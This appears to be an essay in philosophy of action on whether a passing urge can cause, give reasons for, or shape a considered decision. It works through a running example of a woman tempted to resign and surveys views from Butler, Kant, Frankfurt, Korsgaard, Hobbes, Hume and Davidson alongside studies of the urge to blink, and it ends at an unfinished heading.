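# Passing urges and deliberate choice: whether a momentary drive can shape what a reasoning agent decides

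## Urges, preferences and deliberation

An urge is a felt pull towards an action that arises without reasoning and usually fades within minutes or hours. People often reason carefully about what to do and then feel an urge to do something else. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about what effect an urge can have on a decision, and whether it should have any.

A woman spends a weekend working out whether to leave her job. She dislikes her manager, but the pay is good and she has a mortgage, so she concludes that she should stay. On Tuesday the manager blames her in front of her colleagues for a deadline somebody else missed, and she feels an urge to resign on the spot, which will probably pass by the evening.

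Over the weekend she deliberated, meaning that she reasoned explicitly about what to do in order to reach a decision. Her conclusion is an all-things-considered judgment, a verdict on which option is best after weighing every consideration she recognizes, even if she has forgotten one, such as her pension. She also has standing preferences, which are rankings of options that she keeps across times and moods. For years, whether cheerful, tired or cross, she has ranked a secure income above a more interesting but riskier life. People can have standing preferences without deliberating, as most people who prefer company to solitude do.

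She also intends to stay. The philosopher Donald Davidson at first held that an intention consists of a desire and a matching belief, here the desire for a secure income and the belief that staying will provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry explains that most philosophers of action now reject that reduction because they think intentions have their own role in practical reasoning, long-term planning, and starting and guiding action. Once the woman intends to stay, she can turn down a recruiter's call without reconsidering whether to stay. Someone who merely judges that staying would be best may not have decided to stay yet.

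In *Urges*, a philosophical study forthcoming in *The Philosophical Review*, Shaw finds urges in hunger and thirst, itches, the fear that makes a person want to run, the habit of checking a phone and the craving for a cigarette. On Shaw's account, every urge is an urge to do something, cannot be produced simply by deciding to have it, may persist when a person tries to suppress it, and can be felt as a push or a pull. An urge is also an event, with a beginning and an end, whereas an inclination to overshare in conversation is more settled, closer to a character trait.

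Philosophers use "desire" in both a broad and a narrow sense, which causes confusion here. In the broad sense, anyone who acts intentionally desires to do what she does. Shaw gives the example of a person who deliberately puts on a hideous uniform. She desires to do so in the broad sense, but in the ordinary sense she does not want to. So if a colleague says that the woman resigned "because she wanted to", the colleague could be explaining what moved her, defending what she did, or describing how she ranked her options.

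### Cause, reason and preference

Whether the urge can cause her choice is a question about psychology. Answering it means finding out whether she would have resigned without the urge, and how the urge led to the words.

The urge gives her a reason to resign only if it counts in favour of resigning. Her manager's behaviour may well do so, but she had already considered it at the weekend, and it would count just as much if she had felt nothing on Tuesday. It is harder to say whether the urge itself adds anything. It might add evidence: if she has felt it in every meeting since March, she has learned something about how hard the job is on her. Or it might add nothing. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's view, this depends largely on the agent's "self-governing policies", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, specify which desires she is to treat as providing justifying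 reasons when she deliberates. A woman with a policy of ignoring anger would then leave Tuesday's urge out of her reasoning.

Theories of rational choice start from an agent's ranking of options and ask whether her choices fit it. This requirement alone doesn't settle whether a passing urge should count among her preferences, because her ranking may change while she feels the urge. If an agent who has long preferred to keep her job feels a sudden urge to resign, resigning is a mistake by her long-held ranking but may be the rational choice by the ranking she has when the urge is strongest. The theorist therefore needs a further rule about which ranking counts.

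Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Tiredness can cause an arithmetic mistake without being a reason for the wrong answer, and an urge might cause a resignation in the same way. An economist may include the urge in the woman's preferences because this improves predictions of her behaviour, without taking a view on whether she has any reason to resign. The urge might also give her a slight reason to resign that never moves her, because she is so practised at ignoring it.

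If the urge does affect what happens, it could do so by several routes:

- It could bypass her judgment, so that she resigns while still believing that she should stay (when such an act is intentional, philosophers call it akrasia).
- It could enter her deliberation as one weight among others, so that she counts the pull itself, or the relief of giving in to it, in favour of leaving.
- It could change the judgment, so that for a few minutes she sincerely thinks that leaving is best (a judgment shift).
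- It could prompt an act whose effects outlast it, such as a signed letter that her employer accepts before she has calmed down.

An onlooker would hear the same words whether the urge had bypassed her judgment or changed it. The cases differ in how she would have answered if a colleague had asked her, a second earlier, what she thought best. If she had weighed the urge as one consideration, she would have mentioned it among her reasons. If it had changed her judgment, she would more likely have talked about the manager and her prospects, which now looked different to her. The letter can have lasting effects in any of these cases.

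The review *Neurocognitive mechanisms of action control* (2011) gives some support to the idea that action can bypass judgment. It holds that deliberate, goal-directed processes can drive the selection of an action, and so can associations between a stimulus and an action. But resigning requires saying a sentence and having some grasp of what it will do, so it is a less plausible example of a stimulus-driven action than swatting at a wasp.

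### Duration, strength and endorsement

How long a desire lasts, how strongly it motivates action, and whether the agent accepts it can each vary while the others stay fixed. The fact that an urge will pass is therefore not enough reason to dismiss it, though people often do so.

The urge to blink shows how brief a strong urge can be. *Modulation of Frontal Oscillatory Power during Blink Suppression in Children* reports that, in trials with a clear build-up, the urge began to rise five seconds before a blink, peaked 0.4 seconds before it and returned to its starting level about two seconds after it. Yet people often give in to it even when they are trying to resist. When Houlgreave, Uruñuela and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the neural correlates of the urge-to-blink*, asked 20 healthy volunteers to suppress their blinks for a minute at a time, the volunteers still blinked about five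 times a minute, compared with 31 when they were free to blink.

A desire's motivational strength is its power to produce action, which differs from how good the agent judges the desire's object to be. Strength may also differ from how intense the desire feels. Houlgreave and colleagues had volunteers continuously rate their urge to blink from 0 to 100. When the volunteers were free to blink, changes in the ratings explained only 0.6% of the variation in whether they blinked. Most free blinks presumably happen without a felt urge, so this figure can't be applied to cravings or fits of anger, but it is still a reason for caution about inferring an urge's power from its intensity.

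An agent endorses a desire when she accepts it as one she is willing to act on. Harry Frankfurt called this identification in an influential 1971 article. On his account, a person identifies with a desire when she has a further desire to have it and to be moved by it. A man may envy his brother for forty years without accepting the envy, if he rejects it each time he notices it. David Velleman, another philosopher of action, argues that an agent can disown even the attitudes that cause her to act. A person can also fully endorse a very brief urge, such as the impulse to embrace someone after a long separation. So if the woman's urge to resign lacks authority over her decision, its brevity cannot be the whole explanation.

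### What an urge is

Researchers also disagree about what happens in a person who has an urge, and this affects what it could mean for an urge to cause a choice.

In *On the functional anatomy of the urge-for-action*, Jackson, Parkinson and colleagues (2011) examined yawning, swallowing, urination and the tics of Tourette syndrome, which are repeated unwanted movements and sounds. They suggest that urges belong chiefly to actions that a person cannot carry out at once and has to suppress. On this view, someone stifling a yawn in a lecture has an urge to yawn, but someone who simply finds herself yawning has not had one. Across the four behaviours, brain activity overlapped in the right insula, which they link to awareness of the body, and in the mid-cingulate cortex, which they link to selecting a response. They argue that this circuit is largely independent of the one that prepares intentional,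 goal-directed action. They also allow that an urge may never reach awareness.

In *Urges, inhibition, and voluntary action* (2011), a commentary on the paper, the neurologist Parashkev Nachev argues that an urge exists only while some process inhibits the action to some degree. Nachev reasons that an urge comes before the action, since a person who is already yawning no longer has an urge to begin. If nothing held the action back, it would happen immediately, leaving no time for an urge. Nachev concludes from this that an urge cannot be the idea that drives voluntary action.

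On this account, the woman in the meeting feels the urge to resign because she is already stopping herself from announcing it. If she had announced it immediately, there would have been no urge that could have caused her to do so.

In another commentary, *Unaware urges?*, De Haan (2011) describes an urge as a reflex that a learned response has interrupted. The interruption makes the person aware of the pending action, so on this view an unconscious urge is a contradiction in terms. Rivera-Rei and colleagues, commenting in the same issue, argue that if holding back is part of an urge, an unconscious urge would require unconscious holding back, which they find hard to imagine for a cough or a yawn.

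Shaw's account conflicts with both definitions. When someone sees an embarrassing mishap and tries not to laugh, some activity in her will end in laughter unless something intervenes. She also makes an effort to control that activity, and she feels pushed towards laughing. Shaw identifies the urge with the activity. This explains how an urge can produce behaviour, and it makes the urge the thing she resists rather than the resistance. It also leaves psychologists free to find out whether unconscious urges exist. De Haan wants to distinguish urges from mere reflexes, but Shaw argues that for this it is enough that a person *can* inhibit an urge, even if she isn't yet doing so.

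The weak step in Nachev's argument is inferring from a delay that some process holds the action back. Standing up and finding the words takes a second or two even when nothing opposes the action, and a person could feel the urge during that time.

The blinking experiment partly supports each side. On average, volunteers rated their urge to blink at about 56 out of 100 while suppressing blinks and about 23 while blinking freely. Some felt an urge only during suppression, while others also felt it rise slightly before free blinks. Houlgreave and colleagues conclude that in healthy people the urge to blink arises from suppression. They add that tics may work differently, since an earlier study found that the urge to tic began about ten seconds before the tic whether or not patients were suppressing. But even if suppression produces or magnifies an urge, there may still be an urge without it.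 The ratings from free blinking are weak evidence that there is, because people who must keep rating an urge are bound to attend to it and may hold back their blinks a little.

Brain scans have not settled whether an urge is distinct from the effort to suppress it. Houlgreave and colleagues found that parts of the insula were more active with the urge than with suppression, which suggests that the two are partly separate. *The buildup of an urge in obsessive–compulsive disorder* cites earlier work in which the discomfort of the urge to blink rose almost exactly in step with the effort of suppressing it, and acknowledges that its own design could not separate them. All of this evidence concerns simple bodily acts. It is unknown how far it applies to an urge to resign, which depends on knowing what a job is.

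Shaw's definition is useful in practice because it covers a woman who feels an urge and gives in to it at once. It is also compatible with the most plausible part of Nachev's view, that people notice their urges most when they are fighting them.

### How people know their urges

Alex Byrne and Krista Lawlor each explain how people could infer what they want from other things they know. Byrne proposes that a person follows a rule: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it. Lawlor thinks that people infer desires from inner prompts, as when someone who keeps picturing sun, sand and ice cream concludes that she wants to go to the beach. Shaw replies that a person can be bored or tired without an urge to yawn, and that when she has the urge, she seems to know it by feeling it, without inference. The resignation case also seems to be a problem for Byrne's rule, because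 the woman feels drawn to resign while judging that resigning is a bad option. The rule gives the right result only if "desirable" means little more than attractive at that moment.

Rowland Stout holds that people perceive a bodily inclination by resisting it, much as they feel the weight of a stone by handling it. Shaw objects by imagining a scientist whose device draws a person's arm upwards. The person resists and can feel that her arm is about to rise, but she is aware of no urge to raise it. She lacks the sense that what she is resisting is her own activity.

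Tamar Schapiro, who works in the Kantian tradition, holds that having an inclination already involves facing the question of whether to act on it, and therefore being aware of it. Shaw finds this psychologically unrealistic. A person absorbed in a film shifts in her seat to relieve an ache without considering whether to. A trained climber who feels a panicky urge to retreat controls it by refocusing on the rock, without deliberating about the urge.

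Shaw proposes that feeling an urge gives a person a reason to believe that she has it. The person can tell which urge it is from involuntary motor imagery, a sense from the inside of performing the action. Someone hiding motionless from a predator knows that her urge is to flee because she has a simulated experience of fleeing. But imagery alone does not make an urge, because a tennis player drifting off to sleep may find herself rehearsing a stroke she has no urge to play.

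Resistance still matters in this account because many urges are faint and go unnoticed, and trying to control one can bring it to a person's attention. Shaw cites experiments by Morsella and colleagues that used tasks such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. People reported their strongest urges when the automatic response conflicted with the one they intended. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, the woman is most likely to recognize the urge to resign while she is resisting it. She may not notice an urge she doesn't resist, and she can hardly discount an influence she is unaware of.

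## The view that an urge has no say until the agent endorses it

When the woman notices her urge to resign, she can let it into her reasoning or keep it out. Many philosophers hold that the urge counts for nothing until she lets it in, however strong it is. They disagree about what letting it in involves and what entitles her to keep it out.

### Strength and authority

Joseph Butler, an English bishop, gave an early version of this view in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). New World Encyclopedia's *Joseph Butler* explains that he divided human nature into passions and affections, self-love and benevolence, and conscience, and gave conscience the highest authority. Butler compares a person to a state with a constitution, whose members differ in strength but are all subject to one supreme authority. A mob does not gain the right to govern by overpowering a magistrate.

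Butler applies this to temptation with the example of a trap. An animal that goes after the bait and dies has followed its nature. A man who foresees the same ruin and goes after the bait anyway has also followed his strongest desire, yet Butler thinks he has acted against his nature. In a human being, a reasonable concern for one's own good ranks above a passing appetite, even when the appetite is stronger. So the strength of the man's desire can explain why he went after the bait, but it does not justify his choice.

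Someone can accept this distinction and still doubt the ranking. Butler thought that the idea of conscience necessarily includes its right to govern. A sceptic may reply that this is only a point about what the word means, and ask why anyone should obey the faculty it describes. Kantian philosophers try to answer by looking at what a person does when she decides.

### Stepping back from an impulse

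Immanuel Kant claimed in 1793 that an inclination can move a free agent to act only if she has taken it up into her maxim, the principle on which she acts. Commentators call this the incorporation thesis. On this account, if the woman resigns in anger, she has adopted a principle such as "when my manager humiliates me, I leave", though she need not have put it into words. Giving in to the urge is therefore something she does, unlike stumbling when shoved, and her colleagues can fairly ask her why she did it.

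The contemporary Kantian Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, starts from the fact that people can turn their attention to their own minds. A person who steps back from an impulse and looks at it is no longer dominated by it, and she has to ask whether her desire is really a reason to act. Lear (2024), in *To Become Human*, notes that Korsgaard thinks people can step back from anything that enters their awareness, including temptations and thoughts. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a reply to Korsgaard, Thomas Nagel adds that people face this problem only if they are free to question their desires as well as aware of them. Without that freedom, a person might watch her anger rise as a spectator and never suppose that she had anything to decide.

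For Korsgaard, a desire is a reason only if it survives this scrutiny. If I decide that my desire is a reason to act, she writes, "I must decide that on reflection I endorse that desire." The standard for endorsement is the person's practical identity, a description of herself under which she values her life, such as parent or psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who feels an urge to pass on a patient's secret can reject it simply because psychiatrists don't do that. But people can value themselves under foolish or harmful descriptions. Reitsma, in *How a Modern-Day Hume Can Reject a Desire Categorically*, agrees with the common complaint that Korsgaard gives these identities more authority than they deserve.

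Korsgaard's argument shows that a person can ask whether her desire is a reason, but not that the desire counts for nothing until she has answered. Korsgaard compares desire with perception, since people can also ask whether what they seem to see is a reason for belief. Yet many philosophers think that seeming to see rain through the window gives someone some reason to believe that it is raining, even before she has reflected on her eyesight. She can stop trusting what she sees if she learns that someone is spraying the glass with a hose. An urge might likewise carry a little weight until the agent finds something wrong with it.

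### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Frankfurt reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Kant's theory of reason. His 1971 article sorts desires by their objects, using terms that Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A person's "will", in Frankfurt's special sense, is the desire that succeeds in producing action. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be one's will. Someone who has no second-order volitions, and so does not care which desires move him, is a "wanton".

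Frankfurt's best-known case is the unwilling addict. He craves a drug, but he also wants the craving not to move him, and it moves him anyway. A wanton addict might have the same craving and even a competing desire to stay sober, but he has no wish about which of them should win. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that Frankfurt counts only creatures with second-order volitions as persons, which seems a bit stipulative, because an adult without any would surely still be a person. Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is glad that the craving moves him. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, points out that on Frankfurt's account this man is morally responsible for taking the drug but lacks free will, since it is only a coincidence that he acts on the desire he wants to act on. (Whether real addicts resemble any of the three is an empirical matter.)

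The 1971 article is mainly about freedom, while Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, turns to reasons. Frankfurt rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that anyone who wants to do something has at least a weak reason to do it. He argues that a desire gives a person a problem and not yet a reason, because she has to decide whether to identify with the desire or dissociate herself from it. She gives its satisfaction some place in her order of priorities, perhaps a very low one, if she identifies with it, and no place if she dissociates herself from it.

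Frankfurt argues for this by asking when a fact is a reason to act. Rain gives him a reason to carry an umbrella because keeping dry is one of his goals. But having a goal takes more than having a desire. He imagines suddenly finding in himself a desire to kill his beloved son, which instantly revolts him. Shooting the boy would satisfy the desire, but the boy's death is not one of his goals, so he has no reason to shoot. He finds it preposterous to suppose that he has a weak reason to shoot which his stronger reasons outweigh.

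Accepting a desire is usually much easier than this example suggests. Frankfurt calls it the default condition and says that people generally don't notice it. Someone who feels thirsty doesn't deliberate about whether to count her thirst as a reason to get a drink. Acceptance also doesn't require approval, since a person may consent to a desire in weary resignation. Holton (2009), in *Identification*, likewise takes Frankfurt's term to mean acceptance and separates it from endorsement in any stronger sense. So most urges already have a place in a person's reasoning when she first thinks about them, and on Frankfurt's view she has a right to remove them.

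Critics doubt that an agent can fully remove desires in this way. Velleman thinks that treating a desire as alien is defensive wishful thinking, a way of ignoring parts of oneself that one doesn't like. Jech argues that because Frankfurt bases practical reason on caring, his premises make dissociating oneself from a desire little more than self-deception. Reitsma answers that a person can deny a desire any weight without denying that she has it. An addict who is weary of her addiction knows it well and may watch it closely because she wants to defeat it. This answers Velleman's worry about self-delusion, but leaves open Jech's question of what makes the rejection anything more than one desire opposing another if caring is fundamental.

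Gary Watson had raised a closely related problem in *Free Agency* (1975). The unwilling addict's wish not to be moved by his craving is itself a desire, and Watson saw no reason why it should count as more truly the addict's own just because it is about another desire. A third-order desire wouldn't help, since the same question arises about that one. Frankfurt had tried to stop the regress by saying that a person can commit herself decisively to a desire. But as Rippon (2014) explains in setting out Watson's objection in *On the Rational Impotence of Urges*, it is then the commitment that makes the desire her own, and the levels are unnecessary, since a person could commit herself directly to a first-order desire.

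In later work Frankfurt held that a person identifies with a desire when she is "satisfied" with the higher-order desire that supports it. Reitsma explains that being satisfied means having no persistent desire or intention to change. This stops the regress, because the absence of a desire to change is not another desire that needs support. But someone may have no wish to change because she is exhausted or has never thought about it, and it is unclear why that should give a desire authority. Watson proposed looking at what the agent values. A mother who feels a sudden urge to drown her crying baby in the bath places no value on drowning him, even while she feels the urge.

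### Can a desire have no weight at all?

Frankfurt's treatment of the murderous impulse is surprising because he otherwise sounds like a subjectivist. Reitsma defines subjectivism as the view, inspired by David Hume, that all of a person's reasons for acting ultimately come from her own basic desires. A desire is basic if she did not acquire it by working out how to get something else she wanted. For a subjectivist, a thirsty person has a reason to walk to a drinking fountain because she is thirsty. The father's impulse is also a basic desire, and killing his son would satisfy it, so it is not obvious how a subjectivist can deny that he has a reason to do it.

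Reitsma shows that there is no contradiction here, because some desires may yield no reasons even if every reason comes from a desire. But Frankfurt still has to explain why the desire to shoot yields none. The example is puzzling only if the father has a genuine basic desire to shoot. If he really wants peace and quiet, his desire is acceptable and he should leave the room. If a picture of the shooting merely flashed through his mind, he may have no desire to shoot at all.

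Everyone in this debate agrees that the father should not shoot, but they disagree about whether his impulse gives him any reason to. His love for his son and his fear of prison are strong reasons against shooting, but they only outweigh the impulse. Reitsma wants to explain how it could be "silenced", so that the father gives it no weight in favour of shooting when he deliberates. He proposes that a personal ideal silences it. The father cares about being a good father, and his idea of a good father includes a rule against treating violent impulses towards one's children as reasons.

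Reitsma divides deliberation into collecting reasons and then weighing them. The rule applies while the father is collecting reasons, so he never weighs the impulse. Similarly, a pacifist who wants to be peaceful in her heart as well as her conduct may refuse to count a desire for revenge as any reason to strike back. Reitsma thinks this keeps the account subjectivist, because the rule binds only people who care about the ideal it belongs to.

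Rippon argues that this view faces a dilemma. Reitsma allows that people sometimes have good reason to give up an ideal, as when a man with no athletic talent tries to live as a serious athlete and keeps failing. If the athlete may ask whether to keep his ideal, the father may ask whether to go on being a loving father. The father cannot answer by applying the rule against violent impulses, because that rule is part of the ideal he is questioning.

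Reitsma has to say which desires count in answering the father's question. If they all count, the father must weigh the murderous impulse too. His other desires would far outweigh it, but Reitsma wanted to explain why the father need not weigh it at all. If only the things the father cares about count, Reitsma accepts that a desire's place in a person's motivation affects how much weight it has. Rippon sees no reason why one such place should not give a desire zero weight. Impulses that a person in no way identifies with would then have no weight, and the personal ideal would be unnecessary.

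Rippon supports this with impulses that no ideal forbids. Warren Quinn imagined a man who feels driven to turn on every radio he sees, though he does not want to hear music or news and sees nothing good in having the radios on. Rachel Cohon mentions a passing urge to stick a finger into something gooey. Neither urge seems to give the person a reason to act, and this doesn't seem to depend on an ideal of leaving radios or goo alone. Reitsma defends sticking a finger in the goo by saying that it defies bourgeois standards of cleanliness. Rippon treats this defence as evidence for his view, because nobody would need to mention another attraction if the urge already supplied a reason.

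The pleasure of eating ice cream is a reason to eat it whether or not the urge to eat it adds anything, so an afternoon's urge for ice cream is not a clear counterexample to this view. Rippon compares it with an urge to swallow a harmless stone, which does not seem to mean that anyone ought to swallow one.

Rippon's dilemma is a strong objection to personal ideals as the general explanation, but his own proposal is less complete. He reserves the word "urge" for an impulse that the person does not identify with in any way, which is much narrower than the felt pull Shaw describes. The woman may partly accept her urge to resign, and nothing Rippon says would then show that it has no weight. He also argues only that a desire *could* have zero weight because of its place in a person's motivation. Someone who thinks disowned desires have a tiny weight can accept everything else in the argument.

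### Schapiro's inner animal

Schapiro, whose view of self-awareness Shaw rejected, starts from the moment when a person feels inclined to do something but hasn't yet decided whether to. In *Feeling Like It* (2021), she sets out three things a theory of inclination has to explain about that moment: people don't choose their inclinations, going along with an inclination is easier than going against it, and inclinations play some part in deliberation, so a person who is deciding treats them as more than outside conditions to work around.

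She rejects two familiar accounts. One is the "brute force" view, on which inclinations push a person about like a wind. Bruxvoort (2021), in *Conflicted Rational Animals*, gives several reasons against this view. It implies that whether a person could resist a desire would depend on the desire's strength, but people ordinarily think that someone with enough willpower can resist even a strong one. A person can also act on a desire, whereas a wind is only something to take into account when acting. Finally, people make their actions intelligible when they explain them by saying what they wanted, which they could not do by reporting a reflex.

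Schapiro also rejects the "practical thinking" view, on which having an inclination is already a way of seeing or judging that an action is good in some way. Bruxvoort's main example is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whom desiring something means having one's attention repeatedly drawn to considerations that seem to count in its favour. She cites Richard Holton's reply that a guilty person may keep thinking of what counted in favour of the right action without wanting to do it. She adds that the view has trouble explaining temptation. If the desire comes from the same reasoning that has already settled what to do, it is odd that this reasoning should then interfere with the decision it produced. If the desire comes from somewhere else, the account falls back on the brute-force view.

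Schapiro proposes instead that a person who feels inclined to do something is aware of an "inner animal", an instinctive part of her that is already pursuing its object. When someone on a diet sees a cake, the animal goes after it without considering whether eating it is justified. Following Kant, Schapiro holds that the person still has to decide, by working the impulse into a principle that she can find worth acting on. Schapiro calls this the high road. On the low road, the person gives up deciding and comes as close as a human being can to acting like an animal.

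Reviewers have asked how such an animal could influence a decision at all. In some passages Schapiro says it contributes raw energy, which the person can use for something quite different, such as turning a thirst for revenge into a heart-rending ballad. If the woman gets only energy from her animal, it does not incline her to resign in particular, and the account comes close to the brute-force view that Schapiro rejects. In other passages the animal wants something definite, such as cake or revenge. But Schapiro denies that the inclination is even a prima facie reason, one that counts unless something defeats it, so it is hard to see what part the inclination plays in deliberation.

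She does explain why giving in is easier. An inclination lets the agent escape the burden of deciding. This is plausible for someone who reaches for her phone without thinking, but less plausible for the woman, who might spend a furious minute thinking only about resigning and then resign.

Bruxvoort keeps the idea of an instinctive mind but gives its inclinations more content. She calls an inclination a "provisional decision" of that mind, which would guide action if human beings acted only on instinct. Because human beings also reason, she thinks their inclinations contain a rough grasp of why an action might be worth doing. The woman's urge might contain a dim recognition that her manager is degrading her. She would then have good reason to examine what the urge brings to her attention, even if she goes on to reject it. This makes it easier to see how an urge bears on deliberation, but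 it means conceding that the urge has some relevance before she accepts it.

### Feeling like it as a small reason

Ruth Chang goes further in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* (2004), arguing that merely feeling like doing something can sometimes be a reason to do it. She claims only that some reasons come from desires, not that all do. Her opponents hold that only the value of what a person wants can be a reason, such as the beauty of music or the goodness of food.

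Mark Schroeder defends a more general theory in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to act if it helps to explain why acting would promote something she desires. The fact that there will be dancing at a party is therefore a reason to go for someone who loves dancing, but not for someone who can't stand it. Schroeder accepts that this theory produces an enormous number of reasons, some of them absurd. For example, someone who needs iron may have a reason to eat his car because it contains iron.

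Schroeder explains the absurdity by the way people talk about reasons. If someone says "there is a reason to eat your car" and stops there, listeners assume that he means a reason worth mentioning. They then deny that there is any reason, when they are entitled to deny only that there is a weighty one. Schroeder also rejects the idea that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it, so a furious urge to resign might supply only a very light reason.

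A tie is a good test of this view, because even a small reason should be enough to settle it. Suppose the woman is walking home and judges the river path and the park path equally good, but feels like taking the river path. Most people would say she should take it, and would find it slightly perverse if she took the other. But feeling like taking the river path is usually a sign that she will enjoy it more, and that expected enjoyment could break the tie even if the urge itself gives her no reason.

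A cleaner case would be one in which Quinn's man must turn on one of two identical radios and feels drawn to the one on the left. He expects no pleasure from either, and he would feel no frustration if he chose the one on the right. If feeling drawn to the left radio were a reason to choose it, he would be making a mistake, however small, by turning on the other, which is hard to believe. The pull may well determine which radio he turns on, but he could have chosen just as well by tossing a coin.

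Schroeder could fairly reply that people's intuitions about reasons are unreliable when the reasons are tiny. Quinn's radio example therefore cannot refute him, but his tiny reasons also become hard to detect, since ordinary judgments about examples are the main evidence on either side. Chang could say that the man in Quinn's example feels a mere compulsion, whereas the woman finds something attractive about the river path. She would then have to show that the attraction counts as a reason apart from the enjoyment it usually predicts.

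Reitsma reports a middle position from Susan Wolf, who allows odd but harmless desires to supply reasons but denies that petty envy or a vengeful impulse does. On this view, the woman's whim about the river gives her a reason, but the father's impulse gives him none, because there is something bad about killing the boy. Frankfurt would object that a person's reasons should rest on what she cares about, regardless of whether it is good or bad.

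Little of this affects the woman's original decision. Her reasons for keeping her job and her reasons for leaving were not evenly balanced, so a consideration that could only break a tie would not change the outcome. Its weight would matter more if she had been undecided all weekend.

### Reasons and causes

If Frankfurt is right, the woman reasons badly when she treats an urge she has disowned as a reason to resign. The urge could still make her resign, though. Frankfurt says that a rejected desire may defeat a person "by its sheer power", and he compares such a desire to a tyrant, who rules without legitimate authority.

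Kant's incorporation thesis holds that an inclination can move a free agent only when she adopts it, so an urge she has not adopted can never produce an action of hers. The thesis is better read as an account of what makes something a person's own action than as a causal prediction about when urges will determine what she does, because it is hard to imagine behaviour that would count against it. If the woman with the urge to resign does so, a Kantian can infer that she adopted a principle at the last moment. If the words burst out of her like a cry of pain, he can say that this was no action.

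This difference affects whom people blame. Frankfurt thinks that someone who renounces an inclination and struggles conscientiously against it is no longer responsible for the conduct it leads to, even if she caused herself to have the inclination. A Kantian would hold her responsible for giving in. Scanlon thinks that even attitudes a person rejects and controls can bear on a moral assessment of her. He imagines a man who has to keep reminding himself to consider his wife's feelings, and thinks the wife could reasonably regret that he needs to.

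Reitsma also suggests in passing that a person who denies an impulse any authority might reduce its causal power, even if her denial were false. This is a guess about psychology, and the arguments about the father and the radios don't bear on it. Scanlon's observations suggest that the effect has limits, because a consideration can still seem like a reason to someone who has judged that it isn't one. In his example, he is annoyed with a colleague and tempted to bring up an embarrassing incident at a department meeting. Even after he decides that making the colleague look bad is no reason to mention the incident, it may still seem like one when the meeting starts.

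An urge could also cause the acceptance that is supposed to give it authority. For ten minutes on Tuesday, the woman's anger might make her both want to resign and feel content to act on that desire. She would have no wish to change, so on Frankfurt's account she might have identified with the desire, depending on how long something must last to count as "persistent". Asking herself whether she accepts the urge would not protect her, because she would still be angry when she answered.

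## The view that the strongest motivation at the moment decides

If anger can make the woman accept her urge to resign, her acceptance may be just another effect of whatever is moving her at the time. Many philosophers have explained decisions this way, by the strength of the desires a person has when she acts. An urge could then settle what she does without having any authority, as long as it stayed stronger than whatever opposed it until she acted.

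### Hobbes and Hume

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described deliberation as a series of appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about the same action, which continues until the person acts or thinks the action impossible. He defined the will as the last appetite or aversion in the series. Since animals go through such series, Hobbes concluded that they also deliberate and have wills.

The urge to resign is therefore the woman's will if it is the appetite she has as she resigns, however briefly she felt it and whether or not she approved of it. If it fades while she is looking for the words, it was only an inclination. In his dispute with Bishop John Bramhall, Hobbes also argued that a man who kills in a sudden fit of anger deserves his punishment, because all the time in which he could have considered whether killing was good or evil counts as one continuous deliberation.

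This account has trouble explaining what the woman did at the weekend. She could still have resigned on Monday, so by Hobbes's definition her deliberation had not ended, and her intention to stay was only her latest appetite. Most people would say she had made up her mind. Hobbes also identifies the will by its place in the series, which doesn't explain why one appetite comes last and not another. Later writers usually explain this by the strength of the appetite.

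David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), distinguished how violent a passion feels from how strongly it influences the will. He thought that reason alone can neither move a person to act nor oppose a passion. When reason seems to restrain a passion, a calm passion is usually responsible, such as the love of life or kindness to children, which people hardly notice because it causes so little disturbance. A passion that has become a settled principle of action commonly stops causing agitation. So the woman's long-standing desire for a secure income could be stronger than her furious urge to resign, even if she can barely feel the desire on Tuesday.

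Hume called the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones "strength of mind", and he thought that nobody has it all the time. A good that arouses a calm passion when it is remote may arouse a violent one when it is near. He also advised working on a man's violent passions to push him into action. An urge is therefore most likely to prevail when relief is within reach, but its violence doesn't show that it will.

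### Davidson's three principles

Davidson, whose early theory of intention came up at the start, made the link between judgment, desire and action more exact in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970). He found three principles hard to deny:

- If a person wants to do one thing more than another, and believes herself free to do either, she will do the first if she does either intentionally.
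- If she judges that one thing would be better than another, she wants to do it more.
- People sometimes intentionally act against their own judgment, which is akrasia.

Suppose the woman judges that staying would be better than resigning. She then wants to stay more than she wants to resign, because people most want what they judge best. Since she wants to stay more, she will stay if she does either intentionally. It seems to follow that she cannot show akrasia, which here would mean intentionally resigning while judging that she should stay. If akrasia were impossible, an urge could lead her to resign intentionally only by first changing her judgment.

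Davidson's solution depends on distinguishing conditional from unconditional judgments. A falling barometer makes rain probable, and a red sky the evening before may make a dry day probable. These claims don't contradict each other, because each is relative to a piece of evidence. In the same way, the woman can judge that resigning is better in view of her manager's behaviour and that staying is better in view of her mortgage. On Davidson's account, even a judgment in view of all her reasons is conditional. To act, she has to judge without qualification that one option is better.

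Davidson ties wanting only to the unqualified judgment. An akratic person judges that staying is better in view of all her reasons, but judges without qualification that resigning is better, and so she resigns. All three principles can then be true. She is still irrational, because she violates Davidson's principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best given all the available relevant reasons.

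In his own example, a man has just settled down in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that, all things considered, it would be better to stay there, but his feeling that he ought to brush them is too strong, and he wearily gets up. The example shows that an urge to do one's duty can defeat a considered judgment, though people tend to imagine that akrasia always involves pleasure.

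Davidson's solution oddly implies that if the woman resigns akratically, she must think at that moment that resigning is simply better. But she might say "I know I shouldn't be doing this" as she resigns, and mean it without qualification. Davidson would have to treat her remark as a report of what her reasons support, which may sometimes be right but is hard to believe in every case. His account also allows an urge to leave her weighing of reasons unchanged, as long as it changes the verdict she acts on.

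### Can strength and evaluation come apart?

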